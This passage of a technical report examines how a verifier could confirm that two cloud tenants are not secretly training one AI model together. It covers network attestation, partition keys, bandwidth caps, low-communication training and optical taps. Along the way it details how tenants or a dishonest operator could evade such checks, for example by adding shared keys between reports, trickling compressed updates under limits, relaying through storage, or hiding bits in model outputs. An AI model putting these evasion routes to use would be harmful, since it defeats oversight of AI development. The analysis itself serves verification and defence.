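| ConnectX-9 | 20 | 16 | Firmware hashes and versions, firmware configuration, debug status, model |
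| BlueField-3 | 11 | 5 | Firmware hashes, list version, model |
| NVLink 6 switch chip | 19 | 17 | The same as ConnectX-9, plus hardware configuration |

None of these entries names a partition table, the GUID or address of a port, a VLAN or VNI, or a tenant.

The ConnectX-9's hashes of firmware configuration cannot include partition settings, though they are the most likely place in the reports for those settings to appear under another name. NVIDIA publishes reference values for these hashes that every card of the type should match. A's cards hold the partition key 0x8001 and B's hold 0x8002, so a hash that included the key would differ between them, and at least one tenant's cards would fail the check even though nothing was wrong.

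This is an inference, because NVIDIA does not list what goes into the hashes, but its stated policy for other equipment supports it. For the switch trays in GB200 racks, NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements* limits reference values to measurements "not tied to a specific device instance" and tells verifiers to ignore the rest. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* also includes only values that stay the same across machines and system configurations.

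The inference does not cover entries without a reference value. ConnectX-9 has such an entry, a hash of "instance-based hardware configuration", and six of the 11 BlueField-3 entries are similar. Two of those six cover rollback counters, which prevent a return to old firmware, and four cover "security configuration". "Instance-based" presumably means that each card has its own value, but NVIDIA does not specify which settings these entries include. Partition keys seem unlikely to be among them, since NVIDIA classes the entries as hardware configuration and the subnet manager writes the keys while the network is running.

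Anyone with a card and a subnet manager could test whether adding a partition key changes the hash by reading it before and after. If it does, a verifier could at least treat a changed hash as a warning that the card's partitions may have changed. The hash alone would not show whether the card had joined A's partition or B's.

### What the reports prove about A and B

If all 1,024 ConnectX-7 cards return valid reports, the verifier knows that they are genuine and run firmware that NVIDIA considers good. This rules out altered firmware that ignores a card's partition table. The reports largely meet the second of the six conditions (known firmware) for the cards, except that the verifier cannot yet check whether someone has unlocked the cards for debugging.

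The first condition, a complete inventory, is still unmet. Each card has its own certificate, but no entry links that certificate to the GUID the subnet manager uses to identify the card, or to a particular server or cable. The verifier also receives responses only from the cards it queries, so it would still miss a relay through unlisted servers.

The reports also contain no evidence for the third and fourth conditions, that the partition settings match the operator's claims and that they stayed that way. The operator could add the shared key 0x8003 to every card without changing any measurement that NVIDIA is known to include.

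NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 does record a little history, but only about debugging. For each kind of debug token, it reports one bit for whether the token is in use and another for whether anyone has applied it since the last reset. If an engineer unlocked a card for ten minutes and then locked it again, the second bit would still be set. A similar record of changes to the partition table would largely meet the fourth condition.

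### Switches

A verifier who suspects the tenants would most want evidence from the InfiniBand leaf switches, because the tenants have no access to them. But NVIDIA's list of devices that support SPDM does not include its InfiniBand or Ethernet switch chips.

InfiniBand switches instead report through a TPM, which can protect keys and record the software a machine starts. NVIDIA's *TPM*, a page in the switch manual, lists three measurements: the start-up firmware, the boot loaders and kernel, and the certificates that determine which software may start. An administrator can have the TPM sign these together with a nonce, according to NVIDIA's *TPM Commands*.

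None of the three measurements covers partitions. They also appear to leave out the firmware of the switching chip, which checks the partition keys. A verifier could therefore confirm that the switch's management processor had started the right operating system and still not know whether the switching chip was dropping A's packets to B.

Ethernet switches support even less attestation. NVIDIA notes that the TPM commands are "pruned on CL", which probably refers to Cumulus Linux, its operating system for Ethernet switches. This matters less under the Infra Controller, because the DPUs separate the tenants and the switches only forward the wrapped packets.

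NVLink switches provide more detailed measurements. According to NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, a GB200 switch tray has a TPM and five components that answer SPDM requests. Each of these components returns 64 entries, and NVIDIA publishes reference values for 28 of them, mostly hashes of firmware, keys and fuses. NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* (2025) shows that the TPM also measures platform configuration, but NVIDIA provides no reference value for this measurement. The operator's software creates NVLink partitions after the tray has started, so start-up measurements would not include them in any case.

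### What the internet standards cover

*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) sets out the IETF's method for attesting routers, switches and firewalls. As the device starts, each piece of software hashes the next one and records the result in the TPM. The verifier later requests a signed copy of the TPM's registers and a log of what went into them.

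The method shows that a device started with authentic software. It does not cover connectivity, and it leaves the harder problem of continuously checking running software for later. A device may measure its configuration, as well as its code and credentials, so that administrators can confirm that the settings are as they intended. But the manufacturer decides what the device measures. Network equipment also often proves its identity before it downloads its configuration, so a start-up measurement of such a switch would come too early to include A's and B's partitions.

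Fedorkow and colleagues also assume a trustworthy owner. Their verifier is typically the operator's own management station, and they ask the owner to protect the device physically because a thief could move its TPM into a counterfeit. An operator under suspicion could do the same. Owners who distrust the manufacturer's keys may inspect a device and install their own keys. A foreign government could ask for the same right, but it would still depend on the manufacturer's chip to take accurate measurements.

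The IESG, which approves the IETF's standards, has approved a newer format for reporting the hash of any "measured component", which can be firmware or a stored data file. Switch makers could choose to use it for partition tables.

Another group wanted to prove that traffic had passed through a certain set of devices, according to minutes published by the IETF. IETF's *Network Attestation for Secured foRwarding (nasr)* shows that the group's exploratory stage ended in May 2025. A verifier of A and B needs proof that no traffic passed between them, and a list of approved devices on one path would not rule out a second path.

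### What a sufficient attestation would contain

Every card and switch would have to sign its partition tables, including the full-membership bit of each entry and the GUID of each port. The tenants' 2,048 tables, with two 16-bit entries each, total only about 8 kilobytes. Each switch would also report the device at the other end of every cable, so the verifier could map the fabric and detect cards not listed in the inventory.

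The verifier could apply the matching rule to these tables itself, so it would not need reference values for them. It would draw a line between any two ports whose keys match, then look for a chain of lines from A to B.

It would always find one, because the subnet manager can exchange packets with every port through the default partition. The verifier therefore also needs to know what software runs on the subnet manager's server, which a measured start-up could show. To stop the operator from changing the tables with another program, the measured server could generate the management keys itself and have its TPM release them only while its software is unchanged. AWS already protects the keys for its Nitro cards' software this way.

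The Infra Controller would need the same treatment on the Ethernet side. It currently uses measured start-up to check the tenants' servers, when a server joins the site and after each tenant leaves, according to NVIDIA's *measured boot attestation*. Because the controller is open source, a verifier could in principle build it from its code and calculate the expected hash without relying on the operator.

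Test packets would show whether the switches were using their tables, which matters because enforcement on InfiniBand switches is optional. Each of A's 512 cards could send packets to each of B's, and each of B's could send packets back, with one packet for each of the two keys in the sender's table. That makes about a million packets, which the cards could send in well under a second. None of these should arrive, but packets between A's own cards should, which would confirm that the test works. The cards' firmware would have to send and count the packets, because tenants with root access could falsify the results of a test run on their servers.

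If A and B were the only tenants, the verifier would need reports from about 1,200 devices. With 64-port switches, a fabric on which all 1,024 cards can send at full speed needs 32 leaf switches and 16 spine switches.

| Device | Number | What it would have to sign |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectX-7 cards | 1,024 | Firmware, partition table, port GUID, changes |
| InfiniBand switches | 48 | Firmware, partition tables, neighbours, aggregation jobs, changes |
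| BlueField-3 cards | 128 | Firmware, operator's software, routing tables and import lists, changes |
| Subnet manager and Infra Controller | At least 2 | Software, tenant assignments, changes |

The verifier would also need reports from the network cards in gateways, storage servers and other tenants' servers, because any server on the fabric might relay traffic. If tenants A and B shared a fabric with 16,000 accelerators, the verifier would need reports from about 16,000 cards.

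Among so many devices, a few will always be broken or restarting. If a verifier excused them, the operator could hide a relay among them, so the neighbouring switch should confirm that it has turned off the port of every card that does not respond. Updates will also cause false alarms. On GB200 switch trays, the two stored copies of the firmware can differ for a few minutes after an update, and some measurements then fail to match the references.

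### Changes between two reports

Even reports that included every partition table would not show a change made and reversed between checks. Suppose the verifier collects reports at 10:00 and 11:00, and the subnet manager adds the key 0x8003 to all of A's and B's tables at 10:01 and removes it at 10:59. If the tenants were training a 70-billion-parameter model on four million tokens per step, their 1,024 accelerators would take about four seconds to complete each step at 40% utilisation. They could complete more than 800 steps together between the two reports.

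Checks at random times would catch this, but they are weaker against short connections. If the operator connects the tenants for a fraction f of the time, the probability that n random checks catch it at least once is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A connection of ten seconds per hour makes f about 0.0028. With 24 checks a day, the verifier has a 6.5% chance of catching the connection on the first day and about an 86% chance within 30 days. Ten seconds is long enough for an exchange, since 512 cards running at 400 Gbit/s each could send a 140-gigabyte gradient in about six milliseconds. The formula also assumes that the operator cannot detect a check before the cards answer it. An operator that delays requests at the BMC could remove the shared key before the cards answer, so the verifier would have to require a fast reply.

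A log of changes would be better evidence than more frequent checks, and TPMs already contain a suitable mechanism. Software cannot simply overwrite the registers that hold measurements. It can only extend them:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the event)

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values. If a switch extended a register at every change to its partition table, adding 0x8003 and removing it again would leave two events in the log and a different value in the register, even though the table had returned to its old state. The operator could store the log but could not delete the two events undetected, because hashing the remaining events would no longer produce the signed value. A restart clears the register, but signed reports from a TPM 2.0 include a count of restarts, so the verifier would notice.

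Fedorkow and colleagues suggest something close to this, that designers might keep rare, important events such as configuration changes separate from routine measurements. The log would also be manageable, since a tenant of A's size changes 1,024 partition tables when it arrives and 1,024 when it leaves.

The verifier could also receive reports of changes as they happen. Birkholz, Voit and Pan (2026), in *Attestation Event Stream Subscription*, argue that when a verifier has to ask for evidence, the delay before it sees a change "can be unacceptably long". In their scheme, the verifier subscribes once, and by default the device then reports any change to a register within five seconds. The device should send a signed value within ten seconds after that. It also sends signed values at regular intervals when nothing has changed, so the verifier can notice if it stops reporting. A new subscriber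 can request every event since the device started.

The version Birkholz, Voit and Pan published in June 2026 was still a draft. The May version has event formats for start-up firmware, files that Linux measures and the start-up of network equipment. It has none for partition changes, although manufacturers may define their own.

On an InfiniBand switch, the subnet manager sends its instructions to the switching chip, but the TPM serves the management processor. A manufacturer would therefore also have to make the switching chip report each change to the TPM or keep its own signed log. NVIDIA's record of past debug tokens suggests that its network chips could keep at least a simple history.

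### Encryption keys as the boundary

Encryption could make the boundary depend less on whether every switch applies its partition table. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, a group of chip and network companies, published a specification for AI networks in 2025 that includes "secure domains". The members of a secure domain share key material, and their cards encrypt and authenticate the packets they exchange. Cards outside the domain cannot read or forge these packets.

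If A and B were in separate domains, a verifier could rely much less on the 48 switches and concentrate on the 1,024 cards. But tenants who wanted to train together could share their keys, or the operator could put all 1,024 cards in one domain.

The tenants could not share keys directly if the cards generated them internally and never released them in readable form. But A's 512 cards need common key material, so the hardware must be able to pass it between cards, and someone must decide which cards may receive it. If the operator decides, its list of approved cards raises the same problem as a partition table.

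A stronger design would have each card share keys only with cards on a list signed by the verifier. The card would report a fingerprint of every key it held, so the verifier could check that A and B had none in common without learning the keys. It would also report how many keys it had ever received, which would expose a key that someone installed and removed between two reports. The card would have to send only encrypted packets, or the tenants could turn encryption off.

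Servers could still connect the domains. A card decrypts each packet before it hands the data to the server, and an H100 server has eight cards. If seven were in A's domain and one in B's, the server could receive A's gradients through one card and send them to B, encrypted for B's domain, through another. The verifier would have to confirm that all eight cards in each server belonged to the same domain. Even then, A's servers would hold their gradients unencrypted in memory and could send them to B over the front-end network as fast as that network allowed.

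## How much traffic joint training needs: the 2026 bandwidth experiment

Even if the back-end network is perfectly partitioned, A and B can still exchange data through the front-end network, shared storage and the internet. Whether these routes can carry joint training (the fifth condition) depends on how much data the tenants have to exchange. With ordinary methods, A and B would each send a 140-gigabyte gradient about every four seconds, an average of roughly 34 gigabytes per second, which an honest operator would notice. But developers can now train with far fewer exchanges, and an experiment in July 2026 measured how much traffic this still requires.

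### Two servers and four accelerators

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a way to check a different promise, that a company uses certain accelerators only for inference. Unlike servers that train one model together, servers that answer customers' requests can mostly work alone, so a verifier could cap the traffic between servers at a level that allows inference but makes training impractically slow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the idea for fixed groups of chips, and one of its authors, Aaron Scher, supervised the experiment.

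Sarbakysh and Moskvin first estimated how much traffic is needed to train DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, and to serve it to customers. Its gradient is about 1.3 terabytes, so training requires roughly 10^11 bytes per second. A group of 72 accelerators serving the model needs roughly 10^6 bytes per second, or 100,000 times less.

They then rented two servers from Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100s, an older NVIDIA accelerator than the H100. A single 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link connected the servers. A small program on each server read the traffic counters, and a database collected the readings every 15 seconds.

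| Workload | Model | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Llama 3.1 8B and a 3.7-billion-parameter Mixtral | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Answering text requests | Llama 2 70B | About 10 kB/s |
| Generating images | Stable Diffusion XL | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Generating short videos | Wan2.2 | Below 1 MB/s, with long pauses |
| Training with an exchange every 500 steps | Llama 3.1 8B | None most of the time, with spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s |

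The last workload used DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method that Google researchers introduced in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Every group of accelerators starts from the same parameters, θ.
2. Each group m trains its own copy for H ordinary steps, on its own data and without contacting the others. It ends with the parameters θₘ.
3. Each group calculates how far its copy has moved, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
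4. The groups average these differences, treat the average as a gradient and use it to update θ. They then start again from the new θ.

Each difference has one value per parameter, so it is as large as a gradient, but the groups send it only once every H steps. With H at 500, the total traffic between the two servers fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin still easily detected the training, because the spikes were more than 10,000 times higher than the traffic from text inference.

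The proposed limit is 1 MB/s between servers, with an alert when traffic exceeds 2 gigabytes in an hour. At 1 MB/s, the two servers would need over four hours to exchange one 16-gigabyte gradient of the 8-billion-parameter model, which is far too slow for ordinary training.

### Weaknesses of the experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version of the mechanism "trivially spoofable" because the company being checked runs the measuring software on its own machines. In a cloud, a tenant with root access could replace the program and report 10 kB/s however much data it sent. The operator could measure traffic on smart network cards instead, but that would help only a verifier who trusted the operator.

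The program also monitored only the main Ethernet card and the connections inside each server. A complete monitor would have to cover every network card, including those on management networks. The program took readings every 15 seconds, but A and B could exchange 140 gigabytes over a 100 Gbit/s link in about 11 seconds. An exchange could therefore fall between two readings, though the hourly total would still reveal it.

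Loading a model onto the accelerators also exceeds the limit, even if the company only wants to serve it to customers. The experimenters suggest allowing rare bursts or having a trusted server check the model first. An unchecked exception would let A and B get around the limit, because loading a 70-billion-parameter model moves the same amount of data as one exchange between them.

Results from four accelerators and small models are also hard to generalise. The text model fitted on one server, while companies often spread a large model over dozens of accelerators. The experiment did not cover reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, or LoRA, which trains only a small fraction of the weights. Both need less traffic than ordinary training.

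Most importantly for A and B, the DiLoCo run was only a simple attempt to evade the limit, and it sent each update in a short burst. A more careful cheat could send each 16-gigabyte update slowly, over a little more than eight hours, and stay below both the limit and the alert. Sarbakysh and Moskvin argue that cheats could not simply train for longer, because reasonable limits would slow training by a prohibitive factor such as 100. That is convincing for ordinary training, where accelerators wait for each exchange, but less so for newer versions of DiLoCo, where they keep working while the update is being sent.

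### How rarely the groups can synchronise

Recent results suggest that two groups can synchronise every 30 steps with almost no harm to the model, and that the harm becomes serious when the interval is somewhere in the hundreds of steps. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) trained a 10-billion-parameter model in two groups that synchronised every 30 steps. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, was 2.086, slightly better than the 2.090 from ordinary training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) matched ordinary training with eight groups and models of up to 9 billion parameters, synchronising each part of the model every 24 steps. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), the loss of a 178-million-parameter model trained in eight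 groups rose from 2.950 to 3.008 as the interval grew from 30 steps to 240. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) tested longer intervals on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with eight groups. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 17.53 with ordinary training, 18.65 with an exchange every 100 steps, 22.67 at 500 steps and 28.17 at 1,000.

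A and B have the advantage of being only two groups, but their model is much larger than any of these, and it is unclear whether size helps. Charles and colleagues, who tried intervals of up to 300 steps, found that infrequent synchronisation harmed larger models less. Koneputugodage and colleagues found the reverse at 1,000 steps, their longest interval, which did little harm to a model with 160 million parameters but noticeable harm to models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. However, their runs were short. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for about 19,000 steps, so at that interval the groups synchronised only 19 times. In a 300-day run, A and B could take about six million steps and synchronise thousands of times at the same interval.

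At the extreme, separate groups may need to combine their work only once. In *KALAVAI* (2026), contributors start from a shared model, train specialists separately, for example on different languages, and then join them with a small router that weights each specialist's contribution. The combined model outperformed every specialist and a single model trained with the same total computing power. *FlexOlmo* (2025) takes a similar approach for organisations that cannot share their data. Each trains its own part of the model while a common part stays frozen, so that the parts fit together later. If A and B did this over a month, sending one 140-gigabyte copy would average 54 kB/s over that period. A regulator might well count the result as one model, even though the tenants exchanged nothing during training.

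### A and B under a bandwidth limit

Suppose A and B exchange full updates every 12 hours. Each sends 140 gigabytes per exchange, an average of 3.2 MB/s, which is only about three times the proposed limit. But they would take over 10,000 training steps between exchanges, ten times the longest interval that Koneputugodage and colleagues tried, and might end up with a poor model.

Compression lets them exchange much more often. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a 72-billion-parameter model with participants who sent only the most important changes. From every block of 4,096 values, each participant kept the 64 largest, rounded each to two bits and added 12 bits to record its position. It saved the remainder and added it to later updates. This comes to:

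64 × (2 + 12) / 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter

An uncompressed update takes 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter. For A and B, compression would reduce the update from 140 gigabytes to about 1.9 gigabytes. The table gives the average traffic in each direction, assuming a step takes about four seconds.

| Steps between exchanges | Time between exchanges | Full update | Compressed update |
|---|---|---|---|
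| 1 | 4 seconds | 34 GB/s | 460 MB/s |
| 30 | 2 minutes | 1.1 GB/s | 15 MB/s |
| 100 | 7 minutes | 340 MB/s | 4.6 MB/s |
| 500 | 35 minutes | 67 MB/s | 0.9 MB/s |
| 10,400 | 12 hours | 3.2 MB/s | 0.04 MB/s |

If A and B exchanged compressed updates every 500 steps, their traffic would stay just under 1 MB/s. They could also send one update an hour and stay just under the 2-gigabyte alert. The quality of their model is uncertain, because Lidin and colleagues used this compression with exchanges every 30 steps, and less frequent exchanges might magnify the compression errors. The limit is tens of thousands of times too low for ordinary training, but it may not prevent training with such compressed, infrequent updates.

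The limit also has to apply to each tenant's total traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used one server at each end, but if the operator allowed 1 MB/s for each of A's 64 servers, A could send 64 MB/s, enough for a full, uncompressed update every 36 minutes.

A verifier also can't count on seeing regular spikes in traffic. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides a model into fragments and synchronises them in turn, so a 100-billion-parameter model sends one of its 36 fragments every two steps. *Agora* (2026) keeps copies of a model from diverging by averaging only a small fraction of their parameters at long intervals. *AutoLoCo* (2026) varies the timing, choosing when to synchronise as training proceeds, and reached a slightly lower loss than DiLoCo with 73 exchanges instead of 100. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) lets a scheduler postpone each exchange while other work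 needs the network. This is meant to protect customers' services from slowdowns, but A and B could also postpone exchanges to hide them among other traffic.

### Joint training through storage

The participants in *Covenant-72B* exchanged compressed updates through Cloudflare, a commercial storage provider, and never connected to each other directly. Each uploaded its updates to its own account and downloaded the others' updates from theirs. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent an average of 70 seconds on the exchange, so their accelerators were working about 94.5% of the time. They used ordinary internet connections, with at most 110 Mbit/s for uploads and 500 Mbit/s for downloads.

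The resulting model was roughly as good as models of similar size trained in single data centres. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B and 65.5% for LLM360 K2. It did worse than both on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. Lidin and colleagues caution that the models differ in training data and methods as well as in how the computers were connected. But their run leaves little doubt that storage can carry the traffic needed to jointly train a model as large as A's and B's.

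The *Covenant-72B* training run was small by the standards of leading developers. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, it took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, a twentieth of the European threshold. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that earlier internet-trained models used 1,000 times less computing power than frontier models such as Grok 4. The small size of these runs is weak reassurance about A and B, because at most 20 participants contributed to each *Covenant-72B* update, typically with eight accelerators each, whereas A alone has 512. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that low-communication methods increase the risk of compute structuring.

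The exchange would also be hard to pick out from A's normal storage traffic. Developers save checkpoints so they can resume training after a failure. With a common optimiser, a checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that is 980 gigabytes. If A saves one every hour, it writes an average of 270 MB/s, and writing a full update for B every 12 hours would add just over 1% to that traffic.

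The experiment's result does not transfer to two tenants who both have permission to train. Sarbakysh and Moskvin could treat heavy traffic as a sign of training because inference produces so little. Tenants A and B legitimately produce heavy traffic all day, on the back-end network within each tenant's partition and on the front-end network to storage. The verifier needs to know whether any of A's data reaches B, and cannot learn this from the total volume of traffic.

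A and B could use a similar route over the internet. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes a system in which several institutions train one model through a cloud server that holds the shared model. Each institution sends the server only the changes since the last version. The institutions open all the connections themselves, so a firewall that blocks incoming connections does not interfere. A and B could rent such a server from another provider, and the operator would see two customers with encrypted connections to an outside address.

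### Limits by destination and records of reads

An honest operator can set the limit on direct traffic between A and B to zero, since unrelated tenants rarely need to send each other anything. Limits on storage are harder to set. Capping what A writes would achieve little, because one of its ordinary checkpoints is seven times as large as a full update, so any cap that allowed the checkpoint would also leave room for updates.

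Capping what B reads is more promising, at least if B trains on text. At four bytes per token, B must read about 2 MB/s for its half of each four-million-token step. The operator could allow that much, with an exception for restarting from B's own checkpoints. Full updates every 500 steps would need more than thirty times this allowance. Compressed updates would need less than half of it, and B could make room for them by copying some of its training text onto its servers' disks in advance. For a tenant that trains on video, any workable limit would be far too high to prevent joint training.

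The verifier would learn more from a record of who wrote and read each file than from volume, because it could search the record for files that A wrote and B later read. The record would have to identify the server that read each file, not just the account, because A could give B its password. Participants in joint training routinely share access this way. According to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), participants in an earlier run with the same compression method published credentials that let the others read their storage.

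The verifier would also have to track copies, because a third tenant could read A's update, encrypt it and save it under another name for B. Separate storage systems for A and B would make the search much simpler. They could still share public datasets, as long as neither they nor anyone acting for them could change those datasets during the rental.

None of this covers storage outside the operator's cloud, so the operator would also have to restrict internet access. It could allow traffic only to approved destinations, or set a very low bandwidth limit on traffic to all others. At 10 kB/s, a compressed update would take 53 hours to transfer. Engineers could still type commands and read short logs, but they would need another way to bring in software and data. Few ordinary cloud customers would accept this, but a developer that had to prove its compliance with a treaty might.

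A and B might also exchange hidden signals through shared hardware. *MTRDMA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies tenants that share a network card, but it leaves such channels out of its threat model and gives no figure for their capacity. A and B rent whole servers, so they share switches but not network cards.

According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, operators already collect data on customers' utilisation and network traffic, and a government programme could have them share it to detect a run split across several providers. An honest operator might notice that every time A uploads 1.9 gigabytes, B downloads the same amount soon after. The tenants could disguise this pattern with delays and meaningless extra data, but they would have to do so consistently for months. A dishonest operator could leave the transfers out of its records, and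 the verifier would then need its own devices on the cables to find them.

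## Recording traffic on the wire with network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable while the original continues to its destination. On optical fibre, the simplest kind is two strands of glass fused together so that a fixed share of the light, typically 5 or 10%, passes into the second strand. This tap runs no software, so the operator cannot reconfigure it. With taps between tenants A and B, a verifier could look for packets crossing between them without relying on the partition tables.

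Financial markets already use more elaborate taps to record trading in a form that regulators can check. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse, which used 60 such devices in Frankfurt.

### Recording everything that leaves the building

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Naci Cankaya and four co-authors propose taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. They assume that the verifier must not see the operator's data and that the operator must not be able to alter the verifier's record. Their "Secure Gateway Device" would work as follows:

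1. A gateway removes the internet encryption from each incoming packet and passes the packet to the device. Outgoing packets take the same route in reverse.
2. The device overwrites header fields in which someone could hide a message, such as port numbers and padding.
3. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so their timing cannot carry a message either.
4. A processor that the verifier trusts hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends the verifier only the hash.
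5. The operator stores the original data.
6. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the data behind them to a protected facility.
7. The facility hashes the data again, re-runs the computation that the operator declared and checks that the results match.

The hash commits the operator to its traffic, because nobody can find different data with the same hash. Some header fields need random values, which either party could abuse if it chose them alone, so each party commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. A fibre splitter on the verifier's line gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave. Neither party has to trust the other's processors, and both can inspect the splitters.

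The verifier can challenge a random sample of records, as it can with partition tables. If an operator misreports one record in a thousand, 3,200 challenges give the verifier a 96% chance of catching it, regardless of the size of the data centre.

Cankaya would put the protected facility inside the operator's building, so customers' data never has to leave. It would consist of three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three would receive the same data, and the facility would release a verdict only if their results matched. If nothing was wrong, the verdict could be as short as a list of the challenged hashes.

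### Costs and remaining leaks

The *Fingerprinting* paper estimates costs for a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, each generating 2,000 tokens per second for customers. If every token travels in its own 200-byte message, the data centre sends out 40 gigabytes per second. Storing a year of this traffic would take about 1,260 petabytes, or roughly €22.5 million of hard drives. That is less than 1% of the cost of the data centre, and sending several tokens per message would greatly reduce the storage cost.

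The taps themselves are cheaper. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, calculates that 200,000 accelerators serving customers produce about 600 Gbit/s of traffic at the edge of the building. He estimates that the parts to tap a hundred times that traffic would cost $885,000, about 0.01% of the cost of a comparable data centre. That estimate excludes the guards and inspections that keep the operator from running a cable around the taps. Cankaya also had no data on what else crosses the edge of a real AI data centre.

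Some information could still leak through the answers sent to customers. Re-running a model does not always reproduce its output exactly, and a checker that tolerates small differences lets a sender hide about 0.1 bits per token. Across 200,000 accelerators, that adds up to 40 Mbit/s, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. If A used its 512 accelerators to serve customers, it could hide about 100 kbit/s and send B a compressed 1.9-gigabyte update in about 41 hours. Exact re-execution would close this channel, and *Fingerprinting* cites recent software that makes it practical on some systems.

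They leave several problems to others, including finding undeclared accelerators and guarding the building against radio signals and hidden cables. They also place no limit on what someone could smuggle in with customers' prompts. Their device makes the results of a secret computation hard to get out but does not stop the computation itself, so A and B could train a model together inside the building and have difficulty only when they tried to remove it.

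### Placing taps between A and B

Taps at the edge of the building do not record traffic that A sends to B inside it. *Fingerprinting* leaves taps on the back-end network to later work, but Cankaya has examined where they could be placed. A tap on that network records only traffic that reaches its level of the network, so it misses traffic that turns back at a lower level.

A's and B's cards need a fabric of 32 leaf and 16 spine switches. Each leaf switch has 32 cables down to network cards and 32 up to the spines. This follows the usual design of a "fat tree", in which a switch has at least as much bandwidth upwards as downwards, according to AMD.

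Suppose the operator gives A 16 leaf switches and B the other 16. Every packet from A to B then has to cross one of the cables between A's leaf switches and the spines:

16 × 32 = 512

The verifier would need taps on those 512 cables, or on all 1,024 if it also wanted to check B's side.

If A and B instead have 16 cards each under every leaf switch, a packet can go from A's card to the leaf switch and straight down to B's, so taps on all 1,024 cables to the spines could miss every exchange between them. Even one shared leaf switch is enough for this, because a single pair of 400 Gbit/s cards could send a 140-gigabyte gradient in 2.8 seconds. The verifier would have to move its taps to the cables between A's cards and the leaf switches.

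There are 512 of those as well, so mixing the tenants does not increase the number of taps, but it moves them to cables that are much harder to tap.

The total also stays at 512 if thousands of other accelerators share the fabric. A relay through a third tenant still has to use A's cables, so the verifier can tap those and ignore the rest. Attestation, by contrast, would need reports from every card that might act as a relay.

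If the tenants have separate leaf switches, an even simpler option is for the operator to rewire the fabric so that A's 512 upward cables exactly fill eight spine switches and B's fill the other eight. No back-end cable would then connect the tenants, and the verifier could inspect the wiring instead of recording traffic.

A would also need taps on its front-end cables, at least one for each of its 64 servers. These would capture the files A writes to shared storage, and taps on B's cables would capture what B reads. Cankaya thinks taps could hash all storage traffic for about 0.3 to 0.5% of the cost of the data centre. The verifier would then have a record of reads and writes that the operator could not edit. Someone would have to keep the hashed files, but this is affordable. A year of A's hourly checkpoints would take up about 8.6 petabytes, and the hard drives to store them would cost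 about €150,000 at the price in the *Fingerprinting* paper.

### Sampling the back-end network

Back-end traffic is far too heavy to store. Cankaya proposes putting splitters on every cable and connecting them to an optical switch, which passes the light from one randomly chosen cable at a time to a processor. He estimates that this equipment would cost $25,000 for a unit of 256 accelerators, about 0.2% of the unit's price. The operator cannot avoid the observed cable if it does not know which one it is.

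He expects to keep only about 0.01% of the traffic, because he wants to save gradients and other intermediate results to check later. The processor only has to read addresses to find packets from A to B, so it could check every packet on the chosen cable.

Suppose two such samplers each cover 256 of A's cables, and A sends B a compressed update every 35 minutes over a single cable. Each update has a 1 in 256 chance of crossing the cable under observation. The verifier has about a 15% chance of catching at least one update on the first day and more than a 99% chance within 30 days. If A spread its updates over more cables, the chance would rise. To see what B sends back, the verifier would need twice the equipment.

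Addresses are useful only if the verifier knows which tenant each one belongs to. On InfiniBand, the operator's subnet manager assigns them, so a dishonest operator could list one of B's addresses as A's. The verifier would need an independent list that ties each address to a physical card.

### Light, copper and supply

A splitter diverts some of the light from the working connection, so the connection needs light to spare. According to Cankaya, the single-mode fibre that usually joins large units of accelerators can lose 5 to 10% of its light and still work. Inside a unit, operators often use cheaper multimode fibre over short distances, and with the usual patch panels those links have too little light left for a splitter. Replacing their optical parts would cost about 1% of the price of the data centre, while ordering suitable parts from the start would cost about 0.1%.

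A tap may make even a suitable link less reliable. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centres in which some links already receive much less light than others, and he expects a 10% splitter to cause measurably more failures across a large network. During training, a brief fault on one link can interrupt hundreds of accelerators.

A tap on a copper cable cannot split the signal in this way. It has to digitize the signal and resend it, which adds delay and requires help from the maker of the switch or the signal-boosting chip. Copper carries NVLink traffic inside the newer racks, so if A and B shared one of those racks, they could exchange gradients without passing through any optical tap.

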